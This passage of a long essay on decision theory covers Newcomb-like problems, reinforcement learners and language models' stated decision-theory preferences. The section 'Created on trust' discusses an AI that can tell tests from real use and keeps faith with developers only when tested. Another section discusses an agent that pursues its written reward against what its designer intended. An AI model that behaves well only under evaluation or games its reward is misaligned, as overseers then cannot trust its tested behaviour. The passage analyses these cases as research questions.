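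FDT wins here because the CDT players leave one another out of their calculations. Topper reasons that a follower of CDT treats her own guess as independent of other people's and so can't use it to predict theirs, but acknowledges that the resulting behaviour is "perhaps rather shallow". Although a follower of CDT can't think that her guess affects the others, she can still forecast their guesses, and after a few rounds she could look at their earlier ones. If both groups forecast everyone correctly, both would guess 20, and neither would have an advantage.

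Topper also offers the simulations as a picture of human history. On this picture, people benefit from being trustworthy because others can partly read their intentions, and a commitment to honour may have evolved into the way people reason. This is close to Barta's account of Parfitian filters, and the simulations give it some support by showing that trustworthy agents can spread when others can recognize them. But every agent in the program wants only its own earnings, so selection can act only on how it chooses. Suppose a follower of CDT in the prisoner's dilemma gave off a recognizable signal of her own and, like Schwarz's unselfish prisoner, cared about her partner's earnings as much as her own whenever the partner gave off the same signal. She would cooperate with her own kind, defect against everyone else, and earn as much as a follower of FDT.

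## What training builds into artificial agents

Reinforcement learning, a common way to train artificial agents, changes a single agent, whereas natural selection changes a population. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm makes highly rewarded acts more likely. Like selection, this training acts on behaviour, so quite different decision rules could result from the same training. But someone has to decide how to assign the rewards, and that person's views about decision theory can influence the agent's behaviour.

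### The agent and its overseer

Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent that cares only about the score an overseer gives it. After the agent acts, the overseer, which may be a person or a program, estimates how well things have gone by the designer's utility function U, and the estimate is the score. If a is the act and o is what the overseer has seen of the world, the overseer could use either of these formulas:

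evidential: score = E[U | a, o]
causal: score = E[U | do(a), o].

E stands for an expected value and "do" for an intervention as before. The agent needs a decision theory too, because it has to predict its score, and it can follow either EDT or CDT.

Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem with the usual amounts and a predictor who is right 90% of the time, and the overseer sees how much money the agent collects. Knowing the act then tells the overseer nothing more that affects the score, so both formulas give a score equal to the money collected. An EDT agent expects a score of 900,000 from taking one box and 101,000 from taking both, so it takes one. A CDT agent takes both, because that adds 1,000 to its score whatever the opaque box holds.

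Now suppose someone invests the money out of sight for the designer's benefit, and the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. An overseer that uses the evidential formula gives a score of 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. The agent's choice now causes its score, so even an agent that follows CDT takes one box. If the overseer uses the causal formula, taking both boxes scores 1,000 more, so even an agent that follows EDT takes both.

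| Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Overseer sees the money | Overseer sees only the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| CDT | EDT | Both boxes | One box |
| EDT | CDT | One box | Both boxes |
| EDT | EDT | One box | One box |

Designers who want the overseer's decision theory to govern the agent should therefore have the overseer assign scores before seeing any results. Oesterheld notes that this makes the scores less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. If the overseer looks at both the act and the world, designers have to consider both the overseer's theory and the agent's.

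A causal theorist who oversees such an agent can get the choice she thinks rational only by giving scores she knows are inaccurate. She agrees that an agent that took both boxes probably got only $1,000, so the evidential formula gives her the most accurate estimate of what the act earned. But if she scores the agent that way, it will learn to take one box, which she considers a mistake.

The table also shows that an agent's choices may reveal little about its decision rule, since a CDT agent and an EDT agent behave identically when the overseer sees only the act. But Oesterheld's analysis starts from an agent that already understands its situation and follows one of these theories, so it doesn't show which theory an agent would learn by trial and error.

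### What simple learners settle on

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that begin without a theory. Each agent estimates the reward from each act, revises the estimate after every try, and usually picks the act with the highest estimate. In the standard mathematical model of such learning, rewards depend on the agent's circumstances and its act. Bell and colleagues let rewards also depend on the agent's policy, which in this setting gives the probability of each act.

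They illustrate the difference with self-driving cars. If an experiment has a car drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, and other drivers don't know which day it is, careful driving may well do better. But once a company has sold many cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn to cut them off. Careful driving then takes longer and prevents fewer accidents than the experiment suggested.

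In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability x with which the agent takes one box, but not what it will do on a given try. Taking one box pays 10 with probability x and otherwise nothing, and taking both pays 5 more in either case. The expected rewards are

one box: 10x
both boxes: 10x + 5
the policy as a whole: x × 10x + (1 − x)(10x + 5) = 5 + 5x.

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But at every value of x, taking both boxes earns 5 more, so the learner does that more and more often until it earns only 5.

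Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner can converge only on a ratifiable policy, provided its estimates become accurate and it comes to choose the act with the highest estimate. A policy is ratifiable if every act it ever selects has the highest expected reward available, given that the agent is following that policy. On any other policy, some act would have a higher expected reward than one the agent was taking, and the learner's estimates would eventually reflect this. Some philosophers have proposed ratifiability as a requirement of rational choice, but in Bell and colleagues' Newcomb problem the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, which earns less than taking one.

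The theorem assumes that the learner keeps trying every act. A learner that stops may keep taking one box forever because it never discovers that the other act yields 5 more.

The outcome also depends on what the predictor can foresee. If she predicts each act, including experimental ones, with 90% accuracy, then taking one box earns 9 on average and taking both earns 6, and the learner finds this out from experience. Selection among agents with fixed policies would favour one-boxers even when the predictor knows only x, because agents who always take one box earn 10 and those who always take both earn 5. This is because selection compares whole policies, whereas the learner compares individual acts under its current policy. Bell and colleagues cite other work in which learners assign values directly to policies and converge on the one EDT recommends.

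Some learners never settle. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death will go to whichever city he predicts the agent will choose, Damascus or Aleppo. If he knows only the agent's probabilities, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always picks the act with the highest estimate can't do this, because whichever city it favours soon becomes the more dangerous one. Learners that randomize more smoothly can do better. In a variant where dying in Aleppo is less bad, those that reduced their randomness slowly reliably reached the ratifiable policy, which is to choose Aleppo two-thirds of the time.

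A learner that randomizes smoothly may still fail to converge. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three acts in which the only ratifiable policy chooses each act a third of the time, but a learner that comes close to this policy gets pushed away from it. They proved that such a learner almost surely never converges. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities, with losses ten times as large as wins, some learners kept switching their favourite act at longer and longer intervals.

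### How language models choose

Some training methods adjust the probabilities of acts directly, without estimating each act's value. Bell and colleagues didn't analyse these methods. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, used one on Kimi K2.6, a language model from China.

The prompts described a game against another copy of Kimi that was reading the same text. In one, two market stalls each had to hold their price or cut it. If both copies cooperated, each got 1 point, and if both defected, each got nothing. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. For each prompt, the experimenters sampled 16 responses, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

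Suppose 12 of the 16 responses cooperate. A cooperating response meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, for an average of (11 − 4)/15, or about 0.47. A defecting response averages 2 × 12/15 = 1.6. The gap is about 1.13 in any mixed group, so training always favours defection, even though the average grade falls from 1 when every response cooperates to 0 when every response defects. As with the learners that Bell and colleagues studied, the method rewards whichever act does better against the current mixture and does not reward improving the mixture.

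After 70 rounds, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT when asked which decision theory is correct. When asked whether cooperating with a twin is irrational, it answered yes 18 times out of 20, compared with none before. On the 130 attitude questions in DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way.

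Rewarding Kimi's acts in a game also changed its answers to abstract questions. That doesn't show that Kimi acquired CDT as its decision rule. A commenter on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* thinks FDT should probably recommend defection in this set-up too, and suggests that CDT gained because it offers the more straightforward argument for defecting, or because people associate it with defection. According to the note, the experimenters designed the set-up so that they could observe the effect with few resources. Companies probably don't train their models on games like these, the pressure in more realistic settings may be much weaker, and other training might easily reverse the effect.

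Without such training, language models have tended to move the other way. In December 2024, Oesterheld and others reported that more capable models were more likely to take one box. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, an informal test from June 2025, found that all the major models endorsed taking one box, though in pilot tests they were less willing to cooperate with a twin. The two problems are so similar that this difference suggests shallow reasoning, or familiarity with a famous puzzle. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* repeated the test on models from early 2026, and they again took one box.

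DTBench is a more systematic measure. Besides the attitude questions, it has 407 questions with correct answers, such as what a given theory would recommend. Random guessing would get 40% of these right, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98%. Current models therefore understand the rival theories well enough to apply them, which makes their preferences among the theories more interesting.

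Those preferences have shifted along with ability. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a 2026 review of the technical report on another Anthropic model, describes a nearly perfect trend in which Anthropic's models give the EDT answer to attitude questions more often the better they do on questions with correct answers. Yet Opus 4.7 answers no when asked whether it endorses EDT. Members of the benchmark's team replied that EDT and FDT agree on almost all the attitude questions, so the trend could equally be towards FDT. Excluding questions that also test something else, they found 17 on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. EDT and FDT give the same answer on 13 of these, so the model didn't fully agree with either theory there.

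When the experimenters who trained Kimi directly asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory they preferred, each model named functional decision theory (FDT) 100 times out of 100.

Nobody has established why the trend exists. Better reasoning might lead models towards one-boxing, or developers might be training them on more text from LessWrong, where one-boxing is popular. The measurements are also based on models' answers to hypothetical cases, and the reasons models give may not be what produces their choices. Anthropic now includes a decision theory evaluation in the safety reports it publishes with its models, so more evidence should follow.

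### Reward as evidence of what the designer wanted

A model that can reason about decision theory can also reason about how developers trained it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes an agent that reasons about how its designer chose its reward function. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice expects a robot called Rob to travel over terrain with lawns and dirt paths, and she rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. Rob then encounters lava, which Alice never considered. If Rob takes the written reward as its goal, it may drive straight through the lava.

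Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want the robot to treat the written reward as an observation about what Alice wanted when she had a particular training environment in mind. Let r* be her true reward function, r the one she wrote, and M the training environment. The probability that she would write r is

P(r | r*, M) ∝ exp(β × E[r* | r, M]).

The expected value is the amount of true reward that a robot would earn in the training environment if it followed r. The number β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. If β is zero, she writes rewards at random, and if it is large, she almost always writes one that works well for her purposes. The robot then applies Bayes' rule:

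P(r* | r, M) ∝ P(r | r*, M) × P(r*).

Suppose Alice could have written only two reward functions, one that sends Rob along the dirt path and one that sends it across the grass. Her preferred route is worth 2 more to her than the other, and β is 1. She writes the dirt reward with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, if she prefers dirt, and with probability 0.12 if she prefers grass. Rob starts at even odds between the two preferences, so when it finds the dirt reward in its program, it becomes 88% confident that she prefers dirt.

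The same reward gives Rob no information about lava. The training environment had no lava, so Alice was equally likely to write this reward whether or not she hated lava. If Rob began with a probability of 0.5 that lava is harmful, its probability is still 0.5. Suppose a shortcut across the lava is worth 5 if lava is harmless and −95 if it is harmful, and the long way round is worth 0. The shortcut's expected value is 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 95 = −45, so Rob takes the long way round.

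If there had been lava across the shortest route in training, a reward that ignored lava would have sent Rob through it. A competent designer who minded would have noticed and changed the reward, so Rob could instead infer from Alice's silence about lava that she probably didn't mind. As with the inherited fear of snakes, what an agent should learn from something built into it depends on the conditions under which it was built in.

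But Rob's caution depends on its prior. If it initially assigned less than a 5% chance to lava being harmful, the shortcut would have the higher expected value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning, which avoids places where the possible true rewards differ widely. In their simulations, the robot avoided lava even when the designer had given it no way to label lava as such.

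This design treats origins as ordinary evidence. The robot's history affects its beliefs about which outcomes are good, and it needs no new theory of how to respond to predictors. But the evidence matters to the robot only because it already wants what Alice wanted. An agent whose goal is the written reward itself could study the same history, reach the same conclusions about Alice, and still drive through the lava. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models such an agent, which optimizes an approximation to the designer's true reward because the true one is too complex to write down exactly. Telling that agent more about its training would help it predict what the designer will do, but would give it no reason to care about the designer's intentions.

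### Created on trust

HonoredB's argument about Prometheus might give an AI a reason to keep faith with its developers. In a comment on *You're in Newcomb's Box*, HonoredB called this possibility "a truly marvelous hack". The developers would build the AI only if they predicted that it would keep faith with them, and they would tell it this. An AI that follows FDT or UDT and values its existence would then keep faith for the same reason that it would leave Box A behind.

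Modern training makes this more plausible than HonoredB's argument about evolution does. Developers test the same model that they later release. If the model can't tell a test from real use, FDT treats its behaviour in both as the output of one procedure. The model then has a reason to stay loyal even when it is in real use and betrayal would benefit it. But if it can tell the difference, it can stay loyal only in tests, and the tests alone give it no reason to do more. The developers would then need some other way to predict its behaviour after release, and that prediction would have to depend on the model's own reasoning.

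A model that follows CDT or EDT and knows that it exists and is in real use gets no reason from the argument. Neither does a model that doesn't value having existed or what it can achieve by existing. The argument works equally well for malicious creators, since it depends on what they predicted and not on their intentions.

An explicit promise might provide a firmer basis for trust. Under one plan, developers would find or make an AI about as capable as a human and so honourable that it would keep its word even in extreme circumstances. They would offer to release it and let it become far more powerful. In return, it would promise to prevent all other attempts to build such AI for 1,000 years and then share the universe equally with humanity. Nobody could force it to keep the promise after its release.

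The argument that the AI will keep its promise assumes it has two traits that some people seem to have: it never lies, and it can make itself into an agent that will do a particular thing. It can therefore answer the offer only with a truthful yes or no. If it prefers the deal to staying where it is, it commits itself, says yes, and later keeps its promise. Unlike HonoredB's argument, this one doesn't require the AI to choose as though its existence were still in question. The AI already exists when it hears the offer, and its commitment causes its release, so even a follower of CDT would have a reason to commit. Philosophers could still dispute, as Parfit and Gauthier did, whether keeping the promise would be rational later, but the developers only need to be right that the AI will keep it.

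The promise gives an honourable AI a reason to help people it would otherwise have no particular wish to help. Supporters of the plan can accept the objection that a dishonourable AI would also say yes, because the promise isn't meant to reveal which AIs are honourable. The developers would have to establish an AI's honour beforehand, and nobody yet knows how.

A sense of honour may also not be enough to make an AI keep the bargain. Many people who keep their promises to friends might not feel bound by a bargain with alien captors, unless perhaps they had thought about cases like Parfit's hitchhiker. If a little philosophy can make people feel bound, further thought might undo that feeling in an AI as it grows. The AI might also see the offer as merely a mechanism that releases anyone who says yes. And an agent that honours every promise gives kidnappers a reason to extort promises from it.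 A more careful agent would keep only fair bargains, but an AI might not consider this bargain fair if its developers could pause it for refusing.

### Whether training history should unsettle an AI's values

An AI that keeps its commitments because of its values could still lose those values by reflecting on where they came from. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (2024) examines this danger through arguments like Street's, which use the evolutionary origins of human values to cast doubt on them.

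An AI could apply the same reasoning to its training, which rewarded it for responses that people approved of, whether or not the responses were right. How much this should trouble the AI depends on its aim. Dale and Saad distinguish several targets that developers might give an AI, including what people prefer, the outcome of a fair procedure such as a vote, and what is really good. If the AI aims to do what people prefer, getting that aim from training doesn't show that it has made a mistake. Its training history is then useful mainly as evidence about people's preferences, as in Alice's case. If it aims to do what is really good, and relies on moral beliefs from training, the history may give it a reason to doubt those beliefs.

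Dale and Saad warn against relying on this distinction too heavily. People want to act rightly, so their preferences often depend on what they believe is right. An AI that aimed to satisfy the preferences people would have with full information would therefore have to consider whether the debunking arguments would change those preferences. Even a narrower argument that undermined only the belief that humans matter more than other beings would leave the AI without an answer about how to weigh human interests against those of AIs.

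Dale and Saad point out that an AI might change its values in response to a debunking argument even if the argument is unsound. They suggest using these arguments as a test, since a system that abandons its values on hearing them would probably be vulnerable to other arguments. A system could pass by finding a flaw in the argument, or by having goals that don't depend on any belief the argument attacks. An agent that simply wants its written reward would still drive through the lava, but it would pass in the second way, because it never took the reward to be good in any further sense.

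## Whether the rival accounts can be told apart

Selection and training act on what agents do, and an outside observer can usually see little else. Someone who watches a rescued hitchhiker pay her driver could explain it by unusual beliefs, unusual desires or an unusual decision rule. If each explanation can be made to fit whatever she does, then whether facts about an agent's origins belong in its beliefs or in its decision theory may be only a choice of description.

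### The same choices from different beliefs and desires

This worry has a mathematical basis in a result Hanson cited to Dai, that for any pair of prior and utility function, many other pairs produce exactly the same choices.

Suppose a farmer can choose between a ticket that pays $200 if the harvest is good and one that pays $100 if it is bad, and she takes the $100 ticket. She might think good and bad harvests are equally likely but value a dollar three times as much after a bad one, when she is poor. Or she might value a dollar the same after either harvest and think the harvest will probably be bad.

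| | Probability of a bad harvest | Value of $1 after a good harvest | Value of $1 after a bad harvest | Ticket paying $200 if good | Ticket paying $100 if bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She needs money more in bad years | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 100 | 150 |
| She expects a bad year | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 75 |

A ticket that pays g dollars after a good harvest and b dollars after a bad one is worth 0.5g + 1.5b to the needy farmer and 0.25g + 0.75b to the gloomy one. The second figure is always half the first, so both farmers rank all such tickets in the same order.

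*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* gives the general formula. Choose any positive number γ(s) for each state s, and replace the agent's probabilities π and utilities u with

new probability of s = π(s) × γ(s) / E(γ)
new utility in s = u / γ(s),

where E(γ) is the average of γ under the old probabilities. When one multiplies probability by utility, γ(s) cancels, and every act's expected utility is simply divided by E(γ). Setting γ at 1 for a good harvest and 3 for a bad one turns the needy farmer into the gloomy one. Savage's theory yields a unique prior only on the assumption that a consequence is worth the same in every state, and the agent's choices don't establish that. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, treats it as well known that ordinary choice data cannot reveal beliefs without this assumption.

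Ordinary evidence doesn't distinguish the two farmers either. If a forecaster who is right 80% of the time predicts a good harvest, both farmers conditionalize on the prediction. The value of the $200 ticket relative to the other ticket then quadruples for each of them, so both switch to it.

An observer who assumes that the farmer's prior fits the forecasts she receives can infer it from how often her choices change. The forecaster will predict a bad harvest half the time if bad harvests have a probability of 0.5, but 65% of the time if they have a probability of 0.75 (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2). Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, proves more generally that an observer can recover both beliefs and state-dependent utilities by watching how often an agent makes each choice under two sources of information, one strictly more informative than the other. One source is enough if the observer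 already knows how reliable it is. Tsakas's method instead infers the agent's beliefs about the state from her beliefs about a further variable, in which she has no stake once the state is settled.

Lu's result assumes that new information changes the agent's beliefs but not her tastes, as UC Irvine's *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016), a summary of a talk he gave, states openly. Anyone who accepts this assumption can treat the farmers as different people. *Realism and representations in decision theory* reaches a similar conclusion from the philosophy of mind, arguing that two descriptions can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. A simpler test would be to insure the farmer against poverty. She would then lose her special interest in the bad-harvest ticket if she was needy, but keep it if she was gloomy.

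### Where to draw the line

Hanson would put the farmer's expectations about the weather in her prior and her need for money in her utility function. He thinks she should revise her probability if she is gloomy only because of a randomly inherited gene, but that she has nothing to revise if she is choosing her ticket because a bad harvest would leave her poor. Since she could choose the same ticket for either reason, her choice can't show whether his criticism applies to her.

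Dai moved towards a view that almost removes the boundary. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* considers what a prior over possible worlds might measure, such as how likely each world is to be the real one, or how real each world is. Dai leans towards the idea that all possible worlds are real and that an agent's prior measures how much she cares about each. Every interpretation makes the prior somewhat arbitrary, but he finds this less troubling if the prior is a kind of value. He also considers whether evolution could have given people a prior they can trust. It could have only to the extent that selection works like Bayesian updating, and then the same question arises about the prior that selection started from.

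On this interpretation, the gloomy farmer has made no mistake. She cares more about worlds in which the harvest fails, and Hanson would need a new reason why she should stop. A commenter objected that people who could choose their priors might as well adopt one that favours worlds where everything goes their way. Dai answered that people also care about other worlds. That explains why they don't adopt such a prior, but it offers little argument against someone who did.

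Barta would assign much more to the agent's beliefs. On his theory 1b, the survivor needs no additional value such as honour, because she assigns different probabilities to the results of her acts. When she imagines keeping the money, she lowers the probability that she was rescued. But she is standing in the city and knows that she was rescued, so the lower probability can't be her belief about her past. She uses it only for choosing, which makes it part of her decision rule.

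Changes in values can also substitute for updating beliefs. *Where do selfish values come from?*, a later post by Dai, describes an agent who never updates her probabilities. She starts out caring about everyone, but after each observation she stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

In the desert case, a rescue is worth $1,000,000 to this agent, the fare is $1,000, and the driver predicts correctly 99% of the time whether she will pay. At first she cares equally about the version of herself who reaches the city and the version who doesn't, so the policy of paying is worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010 and the policy of keeping the money is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Once she sees the city, she no longer cares about versions of herself who never saw it. Paying now leaves everyone she cares about with $999,000, and keeping the money leaves them with $1,000,000,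 so she keeps it. A follower of EDT who had conditionalized on arriving in the city would do the same. Her refusal to pay therefore doesn't show whether she changed her beliefs or her values, and Lu's method can't settle the question, because information does change her tastes.

Dai notes that such an agent would want to lock in her values before they narrowed any further. A human in her position might instead see the narrowing as a mistake and try to undo it, and would no longer be selfish after undoing all of it. One reader asked whether people really value themselves more than others, or just assume, without noticing, that other people's experiences are less real. The reader suspected that even a full account of the brain wouldn't settle this without some moral judgement about what to count as a value.

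### An agent that might be a simulation

If beliefs, values and rules can replace one another this easily, a supporter of CDT might hope to get the advantages of choosing by policy without changing the decision rule, for instance by changing what the agent believes about her own position. As Neal argued, someone who thinks she may be the predictor's simulation has a causal reason to take one box.

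*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines the limits of this approach. In Newcomb's problem with the usual amounts and even odds of being the simulation, the expected gain from one-boxing rather than two-boxing is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. This assumes that a simulated agent would want the real one to get the money.

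The odds that the agent is a simulation are harder to settle when the predictor is less accurate. Cooper and colleagues imagine a predictor who tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. If it lands tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. She is right 75% of the time. An agent facing the boxes could be the real person after heads, the real person after tails, or the simulation after tails. A "thirder" gives each of these a probability of 1/3. A "halfer" keeps the probability of heads at 1/2, because the agent was going to face the boxes however the coin landed, and gives each of the two tails positions 1/4.

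Let M be the prize that may be in the opaque box and T the amount in the transparent one. A causal thirder expects to gain M/3 − 2T/3 by taking only the opaque box, because her choice fills that box if she is the simulation and costs her T otherwise. An evidential halfer assumes that all her copies will choose as she does, so she expects to lose T if the coin landed heads and to gain M − T if it landed tails.

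| How the agent chooses | She takes one box if M is more than |
|---|---|
| By the policy that looks best from the prior | 2T |
| CDT, as a thirder | 2T |
| CDT, as a halfer | 3T |
| EDT, as a halfer | 2T |
| EDT, as a thirder | 1.5T |

If the transparent box holds $1,000 and the opaque box holds either $2,500 or nothing, one-boxing earns $1,875 on average and two-boxing earns $1,625, but a causal halfer takes both boxes. The simulation argument therefore works only if CDT is combined with particular beliefs about the agent's position.

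The table also shows three agents whose choices always agree. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) finds the same pattern in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters wake Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't remember an earlier awakening. Armstrong observes that an evidential halfer generally acts like a causal thirder, so nobody can deduce her decision theory or her probabilities from her acts alone.

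Beauty's values also affect her bets, which makes the accounts harder to tell apart. Suppose that at each awakening she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she wants to maximize her total gain across awakenings, she should pay up to £2/3, because a tails coupon pays off twice. If she wants to maximize her average gain per awakening, she should pay only up to £1/2. A thirder and a halfer, respectively, would be expected to pay the same prices, but Armstrong derives them without asking what probability Beauty gives to tails when she wakes.

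One of Armstrong's principles is that if two problems involve identical agents with the same options, consequences and probabilities, the agents should choose alike however the problems came about. He thinks Beauty wouldn't pay to recover her memories of life before the experiment just long enough to make her choice. He also applies the principle to a version in which nobody exists beforehand and the coin determines whether the experimenters create one Beauty or two. The principle implies that they should do what an earlier Beauty would have committed them to do, even though there was no earlier Beauty.

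Armstrong's principle could support an agent who wants to choose as though Prometheus had not yet decided whether to create her, but only if the problems before and after his decision have the same probabilities. In Armstrong's example, at least one Beauty exists however the coin lands. But someone who takes both of Prometheus's boxes will say that her existence has a probability of 1, and that a problem in which it is still uncertain is a different problem. The principle doesn't determine which probability she should use.

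The simulation argument is weakest when the predictor simulates no one. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might still identify with a prediction, because perhaps whether something counts as her depends only on how it behaves, and an accurate prediction "behaves" exactly as she does. They then develop a theory without simulations, in which the agent assigns some probability to being each thing in the world whose behaviour depends on her policy, with more weight on things that respond more strongly to small changes in it. If the dependence is smooth enough, CDT combined with these beliefs always permits the policy that looks best from the prior.

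The drawback is that these are no longer ordinary beliefs about where the agent is. For any problem, infinitely many sets of weights will work, and Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies. Suppose a predictor read the agent's DNA at birth and wrote down "one box". The agent knows that she isn't a note. If she gives some probability to being one because this makes CDT recommend one-boxing, she has changed her decision rule and expressed the change as a belief, much as Barta did.

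Even where the method applies, it may permit bad policies along with the best one. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora. Theodora has to choose twice, without remembering her first choice, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates. Theodora's choices resemble Dorothea's, but not perfectly, and Dorothea can model each of Theodora's two choices as the result of three simulations of herself. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so she thinks there is a 1/7 chance that she is the real one.

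With these beliefs, CDT permits her to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which is the best policy and earns about 2.19 on average. It also permits her never to cooperate, which earns 2.08. Finally, it permits her to cooperate with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy and earns about 1.68. Each policy is ratifiable, because once she expects to follow it, no single act looks better. A policy-chooser would pick 0.88.

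If the dependence has sudden jumps, the method can fail. A predictor who rewarded only people absolutely certain to take one box would create such a jump. Cooper and colleagues prove that for some problems with jumps, CDT doesn't permit the best policy under any reasonable beliefs about the agent's position. By "reasonable" they mean roughly that the agent must give some probability to being each exact copy of herself that might exist, and none to being in a position that can't occur.

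### Putting one's own decision into the model

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) tries to derive one-boxing from CDT without requiring the agent to doubt who she is. He had defended two-boxing since the 1970s but came to think that complaining about rewards for irrationality was a sign of poor rationality.

His argument is easiest to follow in a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks her intention, and she gets the money whether or not she later drinks. By noon she will have no reason to drink, and she knows this in advance, so it seems she can't form the intention.

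Spohn says the usual causal diagram leaves out the agent's decision, by which he means the whole state of belief and desire that leads her to act. The diagram includes only the drinking, the scanner's reading, the reward and the illness. If she decides before midnight, her decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. She should judge it by everything it causes, and $10,000 outweighs a few hours of illness. So she decides to drink, and she drinks at noon.

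Spohn draws Newcomb's problem in the same way, with the agent's decision causing both her act and the prediction. Deciding to take one box then causes the million to be there. Removing the decision from the diagram leaves an arrow from the act back to the earlier prediction. He says this arrow reflects the common cause that the simpler diagram omits, not backward causation.

Spohn contrasts this with the diagram behind Eells's tickle defence, in which an outside factor influences both the prediction and the agent's decision. He agrees that in that case she should take both boxes, and that someone with a gene that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke may as well smoke. But if the desire caused cancer by some other route, she should avoid having the desire and should not smoke. He denies that he has adopted EDT, because he counts a correlation as relevant only when the agent's decision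 is the common cause.

Spohn's account needs a decision that comes early enough to affect the prediction. Yet in the usual story, the agent learns about the boxes only after the predictor has left. Spohn answers that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along without having thought about it, just as people believe that no polar bears live in Africa without having considered the question. When she deliberates, she discovers a commitment that the predictor had already noticed. Spohn concedes that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account.

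The view that deliberation only reveals an old commitment has a serious weakness. An agent who finds that she has no such commitment gets no reason to take one box, because anything she decides now comes too late. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, reaches one-boxing by adding non-causal knowledge to the causal model. It presents this approach as closer to Nozick's original story. A causal theorist will ask why such knowledge should influence an act that can't affect the prediction.

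Spohn's account suits Parfit's hitchhiker much better. She can decide to pay while she is still in the desert, and if the driver reads the decision in her face, it causes her rescue. But she must be able to decide sincerely, knowing that she will later gain by breaking her decision. Spohn makes this sincerity part of the definition of being decided, so a person who expects to reconsider hasn't really decided. Someone who thinks a rational agent would always reconsider will reply, as Parfit would, that the hitchhiker can't decide to pay while she remains rational.

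Spohn's account doesn't help with Prometheus. He made his guess before the agent existed, so no decision of hers could have caused it. If he relied on her genes, they are an outside factor of the kind in Eells's diagram, and by Spohn's own reasoning she should take both boxes. Cooper and colleagues also point out that, on Spohn's account, one decision affects both the act and the prediction, whereas an agent who may be a simulation affects only the prediction if she is one and only the act if she isn't. This suggests that giving the two kinds of agent information about how the prediction was made could distinguish them.

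### Four hitchhikers

Suppose four hitchhikers have reached the city and are about to pay the driver $1,000. Each would pay if she learned nothing more, but for a different reason.

The possible copy follows CDT and thinks there is an even chance that she is a simulation the driver is running in the desert, so paying is better for her by $499,500, as it was in Newcomb's problem. The carer also follows CDT, but she values a dollar in the poor driver's hands at 1.2 times a dollar in her own, so paying is worth $200 more to her than keeping the money. The policy-chooser uses the prior to compare the expected values of two policies, $989,010 for paying and $10,000 for refusing, and follows the better one. The last hitchhiker pays out of fixed habit, without calculating.

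Now suppose each of them receives one piece of news before she pays. She might learn that her rescue didn't depend on a prediction, because the driver picks up everyone. She might learn that she is certainly not a copy, because the driver worked out on paper what she would do. Or she might learn that someone will burn the money as soon as she hands it over. Except where there was no prediction, suppose also that the driver's prediction covered what she would do after hearing the news. (An accurate driver would seldom have rescued the ones who then keep the money, but 99% accuracy leaves room for exceptions.)

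| | No prediction | Certainly not a copy | Money will be burned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible copy | Keeps the money | Keeps the money | Pays |
| Carer | Pays | Pays | Keeps the money |
| Policy-chooser | Keeps the money | Pays | Pays |
| Habitual payer | Pays | Pays | Pays |

The table's entries follow from how the four characters are defined, and nobody has observed them in an experiment. If the driver picks up everyone, paying rescues nobody, so the possible copy and the policy-chooser both keep the money. Learning that she isn't a copy removes the possible copy's only reason to pay. It doesn't affect the policy-chooser, because a prediction worked out on paper still depended on what she would do. Burning the money matters only to the carer, who wanted the driver to have it.

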